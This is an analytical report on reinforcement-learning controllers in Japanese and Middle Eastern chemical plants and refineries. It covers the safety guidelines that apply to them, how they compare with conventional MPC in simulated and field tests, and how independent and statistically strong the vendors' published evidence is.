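| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical care, or damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Minor injury, or damage below ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the person could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

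A full assessment determines the safety integrity level (SIL) the plant's safety systems need, on a scale from 1 to 4. The guidelines do not allow a machine-learning component to be assigned a requirement of SIL 2 or higher. Designers therefore can't count on the AI for more protection than SIL 1, at which a safety function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times the plant needs it.

In the table, an advisory system needs level 0.2 if a wrong output could injure someone badly enough to need medical care, while the same software in closed loop needs a full assessment. Separate safety systems can lower the AI's requirement, even to 0, if they make the harmful result unlikely enough to disregard.

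Limits on the AI's output allow a smaller, one-step reduction, but only if they run all the time and engineers designed them using a SIL assessment. The public descriptions of Yokkaichi's rule-based limits are too brief to show whether the limits would qualify.

The guidelines also leave out hardware failures, cybersecurity and methods for managing changes to the plant. Following them does not establish compliance with IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Each assessment covers a single AI component at one specific plant. At a plant like Fadhili, where several agents affect the same process, separate assessments could miss a problem that arises only when the agents act together.

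### One closed-loop example out of seven

The 2021 edition came with seven worked examples from real projects. Five concern inspection and diagnosis: two on pipe thickness and corrosion images, one on ageing catalysts, and two on early signs of abnormality. The other two are the Kawasaki and Yokkaichi projects.

Only the Kawasaki example covers closed-loop control. The Yokkaichi example covers advisory operation, which matched the project in March 2021, but ten months later the controller began setting the valves directly. Yokogawa and JSR have not said whether they repeated the assessment before that change. They had good reason to repeat it. They also had the right people to do it, since Kobuchi and Masutani had both served on the committee responsible for the guidelines.

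The ministries published the completed assessment records separately from the summary, so each project's own assessment is public. Neither Aramco nor Imubit's customers appear to have published one. The records describe the two systems while they were still in development. ENEOS (2021) announced its two-day trial on the butadiene unit nine months later. The crude unit followed in 2024 with far fewer valves than planned, and ENEOS now lists it as in regular operation. No assessment of either Japanese controller in its present form appears to be public.

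The summary also gives several targets only as "a certain level", including the acceptable error rate for Kawasaki's warning of unfamiliar conditions. That is reasonable in a teaching example, but a safety reviewer would need the number.

### What the companies leave out

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an international technical report on AI and functional safety, lists measures similar to some of the safeguards vendors claim, including a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits and ways to detect when to switch. It also covers monitoring after installation, feedback from incidents and gradual drift in system behaviour. The companies have disclosed much less about these later stages than about how they prepared their controllers.

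Vendors and operators have not published how often operators intervene, or how often alarms or interlocks activate while the controller is running. The closest figure is from ENEOS Materials, which reports more than 95% of time under AI control but does not break down the remaining time by cause. A plant's DCS normally records alarms and changes of control mode, so these figures should be easy to compile.

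They also have not described any tests of the return to manual control. In a simple test, a supervisor could switch the controller off without warning on a quiet day and record how long the operator takes to notice and whether the level stays within its normal band. Repeating this once a year would show whether operators were losing the ability to take over.

Rules for changing the model are also missing. Under the guidelines, a team should decide in advance when to update an AI component and how to test the new version. The Yokkaichi plant has replaced its model at least once, in 2022. Before the original model ran in closed loop, operators spent months entering its recommendations by hand. ENEOS Materials has not disclosed whether the replacement went through the same stage.

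## Would a conventional controller have done as well?

Most of the reported gains are improvements over manual operation. At Yokkaichi, the baseline was operators setting two valves by hand, and Preferred Networks also compares the Kawasaki butadiene system with manual operation. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of automation from any extra benefit of machine learning.

### What a manual baseline measures

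Suppose a plant tried three ways of running the same column, with the same feed, weather and product quality. All the numbers are invented.

| Control | Steam, tonnes an hour | Saving against manual |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10.0 | – |
| Well-tuned MPC | 6.4 | 36% |
| Learned controller | 6.0 | 40% |

The plant could truthfully report a 40% saving. But MPC would have saved 3.6 of those 4 tonnes, so learning contributed only 0.4. If MPC had used 5.8 tonnes, less than the learned controller's 6, the learned controller would have been the worse choice, and the reported saving would still be 40%. The Yokkaichi steam figure is compatible with either case.

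A manual baseline helps a manager decide whether to keep a controller because it shows the improvement over what the plant had before, but it can't show whether that improvement required machine learning.

Imubit's customers often had no APC to compare its controllers with. *The Secret Ingredient to Process Optimization* (Buenemann, 2025) describes three sites, two of which had none. At a petroleum coke producer, a learned controller cut a kiln's natural gas use per ton by 15% to 20%. A small US refiner, probably Big West Oil, recovered 0.4% more diesel after reducing its safety margin. In both cases, steadier operation let staff choose a less cautious target. A conventional controller might have allowed some of that change if it had also steadied the equipment.

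The third site, a large refiner, had extensive APC but could not use it to solve a problem with filling its coke drums. Buenemann calls a new inferential estimate of the coke rate the crux of that project. The refiner might have got part of the benefit by feeding the same estimate to its existing APC.

Differences in baselines also make published savings hard to compare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a 2026 review of heating and cooling systems, lists savings from reinforcement learning ranging from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy cost. The review does not treat these figures as a ranking because some studies compared the controller with fixed rules and others with a fixed schedule or temperature.

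### The case for learning

The best argument for the Yokkaichi controller is that, as plant staff told Yokogawa, earlier attempts to automate the valves with conventional control had failed.

Vendors also argue that the linear models in most APC are too simple for many units. According to Imubit's *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop*, these models describe a nonlinear unit poorly outside the conditions in which engineers tested it, and they become less accurate as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul. Tan adds that refineries may update the yield estimates in their planning models monthly, while plant operation can change within hours.

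*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2026 text, also points out that a trained policy needs little computing when it runs, whereas MPC has to finish its optimisation before the next move is due. That deadline matters greatly for a robot that moves many times a second, but much less for a column whose operators adjusted its valves every 15 minutes.

### The case for conventional control

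Neither Yokogawa nor the plant's owners have published an account of the failed APC attempt at Yokkaichi. The model may have been linear, the program may have lacked a good measurement of the waste heat, or nobody may have had time to retune it. The learned controller had about 17 months of joint work before its closed-loop trial, and a conventional controller given the same attention might also have succeeded.

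Nonlinear MPC has run plants since the 1990s, sometimes with neural models, so the weakness of linear models does not apply to MPC in general. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a paper on chemical processes, describes nonlinear MPC as the more established approach and notes that plants must stay strictly within many quality and safety limits, which MPC handles explicitly.

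The same paper points out that model-based methods need a detailed model, which can be expensive to build. But a company that trains a policy in a simulator already has one. Engineers could use the simulator, or a simplified version, in a nonlinear MPC program. It might be too slow for that, but the Yokkaichi team's simulator could simulate a month of plant time in a day, so nonlinear MPC is a reasonable option to test.

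Some nonlinear equipment does not need a nonlinear model. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) describes a physical experiment with four linked water tanks, where outflow is not proportional to the water level. Linear and nonlinear MPC performed about equally well, and both did better than PID.

### Simulated contests

An older benchmark shows how much the result can depend on the process. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms with nonlinear MPC on four simulated processes. The MPC program was given a perfect model and every future disturbance within its planning period. In the results below, a gap of 0 means the learned controller matched the MPC program's normalised score.

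| Process | Best learned controller's gap | Worst learned controller's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.211 | 0.304 |
| Four linked tanks | 0.579 | 0.950 |

The benchmark was MPC with perfect information, an ideal that no plant could achieve. The best learned controllers nearly matched it on the reactor and the extraction column, but all three fell far short on the tanks. The comparison favored MPC, both because it had perfect information and because the learned controllers used default training settings.

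The researchers also trained two controllers to handle changes in the reactor's feed temperature between 330 and 370 kelvin, then tested them at 375 kelvin. The controller that had done better within the training range overreacted and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature.

In a separate test, a learned controller had to keep the reactor between 321 and 327 K. Adding a penalty to the reward cut the measured rate of violations from 7.27% to 0.03%, while the MPC program never left that range. Bloor and colleagues found that the penalised controller was more cautious than necessary, so it tracked its target less closely than the MPC program did.

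A more realistic comparison gives MPC an imperfect model and tunes both MPC and the reinforcement-learning controller. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) did this in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, using an automatic search to find good settings. They trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms five times each on every problem.

On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, MPC had a lower cost than every run of the better of the two learned controllers, even though MPC's model had the wrong reaction rates. MPC's cost was 1,332, while the learned controllers averaged 1,346 and 1,400. The reactor changed slowly enough for MPC to correct its errors as new measurements arrived.

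One of two learning algorithms outperformed MPC on a different problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, when the researchers added friction and an uneven track that MPC's model left out. It did better in all five runs and reduced the average control cost by about 8%. The other algorithm failed to learn a stable policy. When the researchers added random noise instead, MPC did better in every run because noise contains no pattern to learn.

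Schulte and colleagues turn this distinction into a test that engineers can run before training anything. It first compares ordinary MPC with an imaginary version that knows all future disturbances, using

knowledge advantage = average of [ 1 − (cost with perfect knowledge / cost with the ordinary model) ]

If perfect knowledge would reduce the ordinary cost from 100 to 95, the advantage is 0.05 and there is little to gain from learning. If it would reduce the cost to 20, the advantage is 0.8, and the test then checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern. On the reactor, the advantage was only 0.003.

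At Yokkaichi, the answer probably depends on whether changes in the waste heat supply can be predicted from other plant readings. If they can, a learned controller could use a pattern that a simple model misses, but engineers could also add those readings to an MPC model. If the changes are random, neither method can predict them.

Several other studies combine learning with MPC. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), a simulated reactor study, ordinary MPC left persistent gaps between the reactor's concentration and its target, and adding a learned component reduced them. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) reports a similar improvement for temperatures. In that study, a neural controller trained from scratch performed worse than even the untrained MPC program.

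*Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Koopman Theory for Enhanced Model Predictive Control Performance* (2025) tested three controllers on a simulated reactor whose production rate changed at random every eight hours. A plain neural policy made the reactor oscillate around its target, while predictive controllers with a learned model kept it steadier.

Of these five simulation studies, only *PC-Gym* gave MPC a perfect model. Two others used an MPC baseline that left lasting errors. A standard method called offset-free MPC is designed to remove such errors, so those baselines were probably weaker than a well-tuned industrial controller. In the vinyl acetate study by Yokogawa's research partners, a learned policy performed comparably to a model-based controller. That result is more favourable to learning, but it also came from a simulation.

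### Tests on real equipment

No published experiment appears to have compared reinforcement learning with MPC on a working chemical plant or refinery. The closest industrial test involved a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, and its conventional controller used fixed rules, not MPC.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both a simulator and the real network.

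| | Fixed rules | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in simulation, 90 days | 8.8 cents/kWh | 7.2 cents/kWh |
| Cost on the real network, 3 days | 8.3 cents/kWh | 8.6 cents/kWh |
| Temperature shortfall in simulation | 1.1 K | 0.9 K |
| Temperature shortfall on the real network | 1.1 K | 3.5 K |

In simulation, the learned controller showed an 18% saving, but on the real network it cost about 4% more than the conventional controller and supplied heat less reliably. The simulator was reasonably accurate, with energy totals within 6% of measurements over two days. The real test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost could be chance, but the simulated saving did not appear.

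In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) for about a month each on the same heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. After correction for weather, MPC cut energy use by an estimated 18.1% and reinforcement learning by 20.9%, compared with ordinary thermostat settings. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 30.9% for MPC and 2.6% to 38.3% for reinforcement learning, so the test could not show which saved more.

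The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. In a plant, the equivalent would be saving steam by accepting a smaller margin on product quality. The learned controller's main advantage was that it took less work to set up. The researchers estimated six days of work for another house, compared with nine for MPC. That advantage could justify using a learned controller even if it controlled no better, but the 17 months at Yokkaichi do not suggest that it carries over to chemical plants.

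Mulayim and colleagues also cite a test in a commercial building, where a form of MPC saved over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Failures there often came from communication errors rather than the control methods.

### A 2 to 3% rise in jet fuel recovery

Imubit claims some gains over existing APC. It reports that adding its controller at an unnamed refinery's naphtha and jet fuel complex, which has three distillation columns, raised jet fuel recovery by 2% to 3%. Existing APC is harder to beat than manual control, but Imubit gives no dates, baseline period or data.

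If "recovery" means jet fuel as a share of total feed, a change of crude could produce the whole gain. Suppose 20% of the feed is suitable for jet fuel and the columns recover nine-tenths of it, or 18% of the feed. If a new crude raises the suitable share to 20.5%, the same columns recover 18.45% of the feed, a 2.5% increase with no improvement in control.

To check the claim, a reader would need daily feed rates and crude analyses for both periods. They would also need the jet fuel's flash point and freezing point, to see whether the refinery had simply moved closer to its quality limits, and prices, because planners may have asked for more jet fuel when it became more valuable. The refinery would also have to disclose when it last retuned its APC, whether it changed the APC's limits for the project, and how often the learned controller was on.

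A gain reported "on top of APC" may also be a gain over manual adjustment. In Imubit's hydrocracker case, the refinery already had APC, but people adjusted its reactor temperature targets daily or weekly. The learned controller took over that job and raised product volume by 0.6%. Imubit's *Naptha System Yield Optimization* describes a similar arrangement at a 285,000-barrel-a-day refinery, where staff had set weekly targets for two reformers, units that raise the octane of gasoline. Over four months, the learned controller increased their combined feed by almost 2,000 barrels a day, which Imubit values at $6 million to $9 million a year.

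In both cases, part of the benefit may come from updating targets every few minutes instead of every few days. A conventional optimiser can also send frequent targets to APC, and Buenemann acknowledges that some plants have done this very successfully. A fair comparison would therefore be with APC using such an optimiser, rather than APC with targets set by hand.

### A fair plant test

Imubit advises customers to record current performance before a pilot and compare the pilot's results with that baseline. This is better than having no baseline, but feed, weather and equipment can change between the periods before and during the pilot.

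A fairer test would alternate between the existing control method, a newly tuned conventional controller and the learned controller. Each might run for two days at a time, in random order. Engineers would discard the data from the first few hours after each switch, while the column settled. The conventional controller should have the same sensors, inferentials, limits and quality targets as the learned one. Specialists in conventional control should tune it, with about as much time and money as was spent on the learned controller.

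Alternating the controllers does not make conditions identical, so the results still need correcting. In the house experiment, Mulayim and colleagues modelled daily energy use as

energy = β × (outdoor temperature − x₀)

where x₀ is the temperature at which the model predicts no heating, and β is the change in energy use per degree. They used the same x₀ for every controller and fitted a separate β for each. The saving is then 1 − (β with the controller / β without it), so differences in weather cancel out. For a column, engineers could fit

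steam = a + b × feed rate + c × outdoor temperature + d × available waste heat + controller effect

In the invented example at the start, the learned controller used 0.4 tonnes less steam than MPC. If it had run on days 4 degrees warmer, and each degree saved 0.05 tonnes, weather would explain half of that difference. A correction for waste heat has to use the amount available, not the amount used, because a controller can save steam by using more of it.

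The plant should also report every hour in which operators switched a controller off, since those may be the hardest hours.

Small gains take a long time to measure. Suppose daily steam use still varies by 5% after these corrections, and the true difference between the learned controller and MPC is 2%. If the days are independent, running each controller for 50 days would give about an even chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, and 100 days each would give about an 80% chance. A 40% saving over manual control would be obvious within days, which helps explain why companies can report such savings more easily than gains over a good conventional controller.

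Alternating controllers every few days would not work for every unit. If one controller runs a reactor hard and wears out the catalyst, the next one has to operate with the worn catalyst. A fair comparison on such a unit would need several full catalyst cycles under each controller, or two similar reactors running side by side.

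## How independent is the evidence?

No outside body appears to have measured the results of any of the main deployments. The figures for steam, throughput, yield and profit come from companies that build, sell or use the controllers. These companies know the plants best and may well be reporting accurately, but they decide what to publish and when.

### Who stands behind each result

The table below grades the published evidence, not the controllers. A grade of "good" would require an outsider to have measured the results. "Fair" means the plant's owner has reported results and at least one fault or lost gain is public. "Weak" means the owner has reported results but no fault, and "very weak" means only the vendor has reported results.

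| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili | Kawasaki | Big West Oil | Imubit's unnamed refineries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured the result | Plant owner and Yokogawa | Undisclosed | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Refiner and Imubit | Apparently Imubit |
| Who paid | The companies and METI | Undisclosed | The companies and METI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who published it | Both companies, METI | Yokogawa | Both developers, METI | Both companies, trade press | Imubit |
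| Plant named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long it ran | Over four years | Undisclosed | Since January 2023 and January 2024 | Undisclosed | Results cover two to four months, where stated |
| Data released | Summary figures | Summary figures | A few charts | Summary figures | Summary figures, some charts |
| Faults or lost gains released | Swings in level and quality | None | None | Gain on the riser slowed | Some retraining |
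| Grade | Fair | Very weak | Weak | Fair | Very weak |

The undisclosed payments matter because a customer that received a controller at a discount in return for publicity has more reason to praise it than one that paid full price. At Kawasaki, ENEOS is both the developer and the user, and it plans to sell the system to other companies, so its claim that the system outperformed manual operation also advertises a future product.

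### What the sources stand to gain

Most of the announcements are joint press releases. The customer's involvement offers some protection against invented figures, since ENEOS Materials would know if the reported steam saving were false. But both companies benefit from good news, and either can keep an awkward fact out of a shared text. The replacement of the Yokkaichi model, for example, appears in METI's minutes but not in the adoption announcement two weeks later.

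Both Yokkaichi announcements also quote Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In 2022 he said that his institute had developed the algorithm with Yokogawa. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement introduces him only as a professor at the institute and doesn't mention its part in the algorithm, so a new reader could easily take him for an outside expert. As a developer of the method, he is well placed to explain why it works, and he usefully points out that success depends on building knowledge of the process into the reward, but his praise for the result is not independent.

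The trade coverage adds less independent evidence than its volume suggests. Control Global's sponsored article on Yokkaichi is based on a talk at Yokogawa's own user conference. The article is a good record of what ENEOS Materials' manager said, but it quotes nobody who questions the figures.

Van der Bijl, who works for Yokogawa's American subsidiary, also presented the company's account at a conference of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*. The abstract repeats the "world's first" claim and the 40% steam saving without the footnotes that explained the basis for each. The 40% figure has now appeared in a press release, a trade magazine, a conference abstract and a customer story, all based on the same measurement.

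An article written with a customer can be more informative than one written by a vendor alone. Travis Legrande of Big West Oil disclosed the refinery's compressed data, which a vendor might have left out. But his co-author works for Imubit, and the two companies chose which results to include.

Analyst firms can lend a product authority without testing it. In Intelligent CIO's *Imubit launches Optimizing Brain Solution*, Peter Reynolds of ARC Advisory Group, an industry research firm, calls Imubit's use of reinforcement learning "unique" and says it prompted ARC to create a new product category, Closed Loop AI Optimization. Imubit could then advertise its product as the first reinforcement-learning technology that ARC had recognised in that category. The product was almost certain to be first, because ARC created the category in response to it. The category also describes what the product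 does rather than how well it works. The article does not mention any test by ARC or whether Imubit was a paying client.

### Evidence on the other side

Some of the evidence would be hard to explain if the controllers did not work. Yoshiro Sakura and Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials have both vouched for the Yokkaichi controller under their own names, and colleagues who run the column could contradict them if they were wrong.

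Endorsements from named customers are weaker evidence when they don't cite a result. Speakers at Imubit's launch event came from Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair, Citgo and Oxbow Calcining, according to Intelligent CIO. The article's one long customer quotation, from Kyle Kuchta of Delek US, is about spreading AI through a company after a first success. Imubit also quotes a Preem executive on the value of working together, but she doesn't mention any measured improvement.

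METI's subsidy also helps, because the companies had to explain their projects to a safety council as well as to potential buyers. JSR told the council about the faults during hand entry, which neither of Yokogawa's announcements mentions. METI is not a neutral judge, since it wants its programme to succeed, and the council's minutes record the companies' own reports rather than ministry measurements. Even so, the minutes contain the most candid account of any of these systems.

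The strongest evidence is that ENEOS Materials has kept the controller for more than four years. Frequent off-spec butadiene would cost the company money, and its operators can return to manual control whenever they like. The company may be somewhat reluctant to abandon a project it has publicised, but that would hardly outweigh years of trouble. Its decision shows that the controller is worth using instead of manual control. The decision is little evidence of whether the steam saving is 40% or 15%, because the company would probably keep the controller in either case.

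### Four claims to be first or only

| Claim | Stated basis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa and JSR, 2022: first AI to run a chemical plant autonomously for 35 days | Yokogawa's own survey | The length of the run, and AI that changes manipulated variables directly |
| Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, 2023: first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant | IoT Analytics' search of public sources | The meaning of "direct control" |
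| ENEOS and Preferred Networks, 2024: first continuous autonomous operation of an atmospheric crude unit by AI | The consultancy Globe-ing | The type of unit, and the meaning of "autonomous" |
| Imubit, late 2026: only commercial product applying closed-loop reinforcement learning at scale | None given | The meaning of "at scale" |

The research behind these claims is unpublished, and the announcements do not state who paid IoT Analytics or Globe-ing. IoT Analytics searched publicly available material, so it could not have found undisclosed controllers. This is a serious limitation because many plants in this industry keep their operating methods confidential.

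The 2022 claim is safest when it specifies the 35-day duration, because ENEOS and Preferred Networks had announced a two-day run on a petrochemical unit in Kawasaki the month before the Yokkaichi trial began. According to Control Global, Sakura made a broader claim in 2026, calling Yokkaichi the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. That conflicts with the Kawasaki run, unless the Kawasaki system was only changing setpoints.

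Yokogawa's 2023 claim could conflict with Imubit's history. Imubit reports more than seven years of closed-loop operation, which would put its first controllers in 2019 or earlier. If those controllers used reinforcement learning, Yokogawa's claim is true only if "direct control" means setting valves and Imubit's controllers wrote setpoints. Yokogawa used its terms this way in 2022, so the claim is defensible. But Imubit connects some controllers directly to the DCS and does not say whether any of them set valves.

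Imubit lists crude units among those it runs in closed loop but gives no dates. If one of them was running before January 2024, ENEOS's claim would depend on "autonomous operation" meaning more than optimising setpoints. The ENEOS and Yokogawa claims are easier to reconcile, because they concern different equipment, a crude unit and a butadiene column, and the Kawasaki system does not appear to use reinforcement learning.

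Imubit's own claim depends almost entirely on what "at scale" means. Yokogawa has sold a reinforcement-learning service since 2023, so Imubit is not the only commercial supplier. Imubit has a reasonable case if scale means the number of installations, since it has more than 100 controllers and Yokogawa has two named process plants. If scale means the size of the process under control, Fadhili might qualify too.

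The four claims can therefore all be true, but only if they are read narrowly. None is evidence that a controller works well, since the first system of its kind may perform poorly.

### What four years without a failure can show

According to Control Global, Sakura reported more than four years of operation at Yokkaichi without "model-related problems". If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

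P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A column that failed once a year on average would have only a 2% chance of getting through four years without a failure, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. But at one failure every two years the chance is 14%, and at one every ten years it is 67%. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 failures a year

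The record is therefore compatible with anything from no failures at all to about one every 16 months.

For comparison, IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. When a failure of that system could start an accident, its average rate of dangerous failures "shall not be assumed to be less than" 10⁻⁵ an hour, according to clause 8.2.2 as quoted in a podcast by Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis. That is 0.088 failures a year, or about one every 11 years. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives the same figure for control systems that are not safety-related.

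The Yokkaichi bound is about 8.5 times the limit of 0.088. The controller would have to run on a single column for 34 years without a failure to bring the bound down to that limit. Four years on one column are too few to tell whether the controller is less reliable than a PID loop.

Marszal considers the limit pessimistic because it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year. He defends it partly because people often change ordinary control loops without a formal review. That concern also applies to learned controllers, since their owners replace the models. A company can claim a lower failure rate only if it designs, tests and maintains the loop as a safety-critical system. Clause 9.3 separately covers accidents that start outside the control loop. According to Kenexis, it allows engineers to credit the ordinary control system with reducing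 the risk by a factor of 10 at most.

The most doubtful assumption in the Yokkaichi calculation is what counts as an event. Sakura's "model-related problem" has no published definition. If the level swung too widely on a cold night and an operator took over, the company might blame the model or the weather. A stuck sensor would probably not count as a problem with the model, but the IEC limit covers dangerous failures of the whole control system. Sakura's count could also include events that the IEC's would not, because a model can misbehave without creating danger. If the company left out one event that belonged in the count, the upper bound would rise from 0.75 to about 1.2 a year.

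The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, although the plant has replaced the model at least once. It treats the controller as always running, but operators may have taken over in the hardest hours.

Imubit has not published a count of failures, but one could give a much tighter estimate. If 100 controllers each ran for 80% of a year, they would accumulate 80 years of operation. With no dangerous failures, the upper bound on their average rate would be about 0.04 a year, less than half the IEC limit. With two failures, the bound would still be just below the limit. A few controllers could be much worse than the average, but the average would be far more informative than one column's record.

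### What academic reviews find

Researchers who have reviewed the field report much less industrial use than the vendors do. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) is the most systematic recent count, with 62 studies selected from 192 records in two databases. About half concerned process control, and 19 came from the chemical industry. Most had tested their controllers only in simulation.

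A study whose title names a plant may not have tested its controller there. One of the six oil and gas studies is called a case study in the Basra refinery, but according to Paz Ramos and Busboom, it used a simulated separator. Among the chemical studies, they single out an experiment with three water tanks as an example of real-time control on physical equipment.

The review's tables include none of the deployments at Yokkaichi, Fadhili, Kawasaki or Imubit's customers. Paz Ramos and Busboom accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excluded press releases, METI's minutes and trade articles, so the omissions aren't evidence that those controllers don't exist. But their search should have had a good chance of finding any peer-reviewed account of Yokkaichi in English, and it found none. The review therefore shows that very little of the industrial experience has reached the scientific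 literature.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. Lawrence and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that reinforcement learning on physical systems was "sparse" and mostly involved tuning PID loops or controlling tanks. They suggested that companies could not always spare the engineering effort, and that the algorithms needed too much data and offered too few guarantees of stability. Honeywell's process control business, a Yokogawa competitor, paid for part of that work, so academic reviews can also have commercial ties.

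*Exploring reinforcement learning in process control* (Rajasekhar, Radhakrishnan and Samsudeen, 2025) concluded that full industrial use would need more research. A survey published the same year by Bloor and colleagues takes its examples of reinforcement learning in batch and continuous control from research studies, not named plants. It also notes that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or remove lasting errors.

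An older, sceptical assessment is closer to what users now say. The abstract of an IEEE Control Systems Society talk, *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, is undated but cites work up to 2022. It predicted that deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but might help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage disturbances such as changes in the weather. The Yokkaichi controller went further by setting valves directly, but Sakura also advises against replacing PID or APC where they work well.

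### Failures that nobody reports

Companies have more reason to announce a controller that saved energy than one they switched off. Suppose ten plants try a learned controller and their energy savings are 12%, 9%, 7%, 5%, 3%, 1%, 0%, −2%, −4% and −6%. The average is 2.5%. If only the three most successful plants publish, the published average is 9.3%, even though every published figure is accurate.

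The same selection can make controllers look more reliable than they are. If 20 columns each had a controller that failed once every two years on average, about three of them would still get through four years without a failure. Those three would be the most appealing to present at conferences, and someone who heard only about them would conclude that such controllers rarely fail.

Accident databases and regulators' files could correct only part of this bias. An investigator may record that a valve opened too far without noting whether a learned controller moved it. If a controller wasted steam for a month and the plant then stopped using it, there would be no accident for a database to record.

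The bias is smaller when a company commits to a project publicly before it knows the result. METI selected the Yokkaichi and Kawasaki projects in advance, and both companies had to report back to the council on their progress. Outsiders can tell that ENEOS's finished crude-unit system was smaller than planned only because the company had published its plan. Preem's partnership with Imubit was also public from the start, so the lack of results is visible. But Yokogawa announced the Fadhili controllers only after they were running, and Imubit's unnamed refineries became public only as successes. Readers can't tell in either case how many other projects began at the same time and failed.
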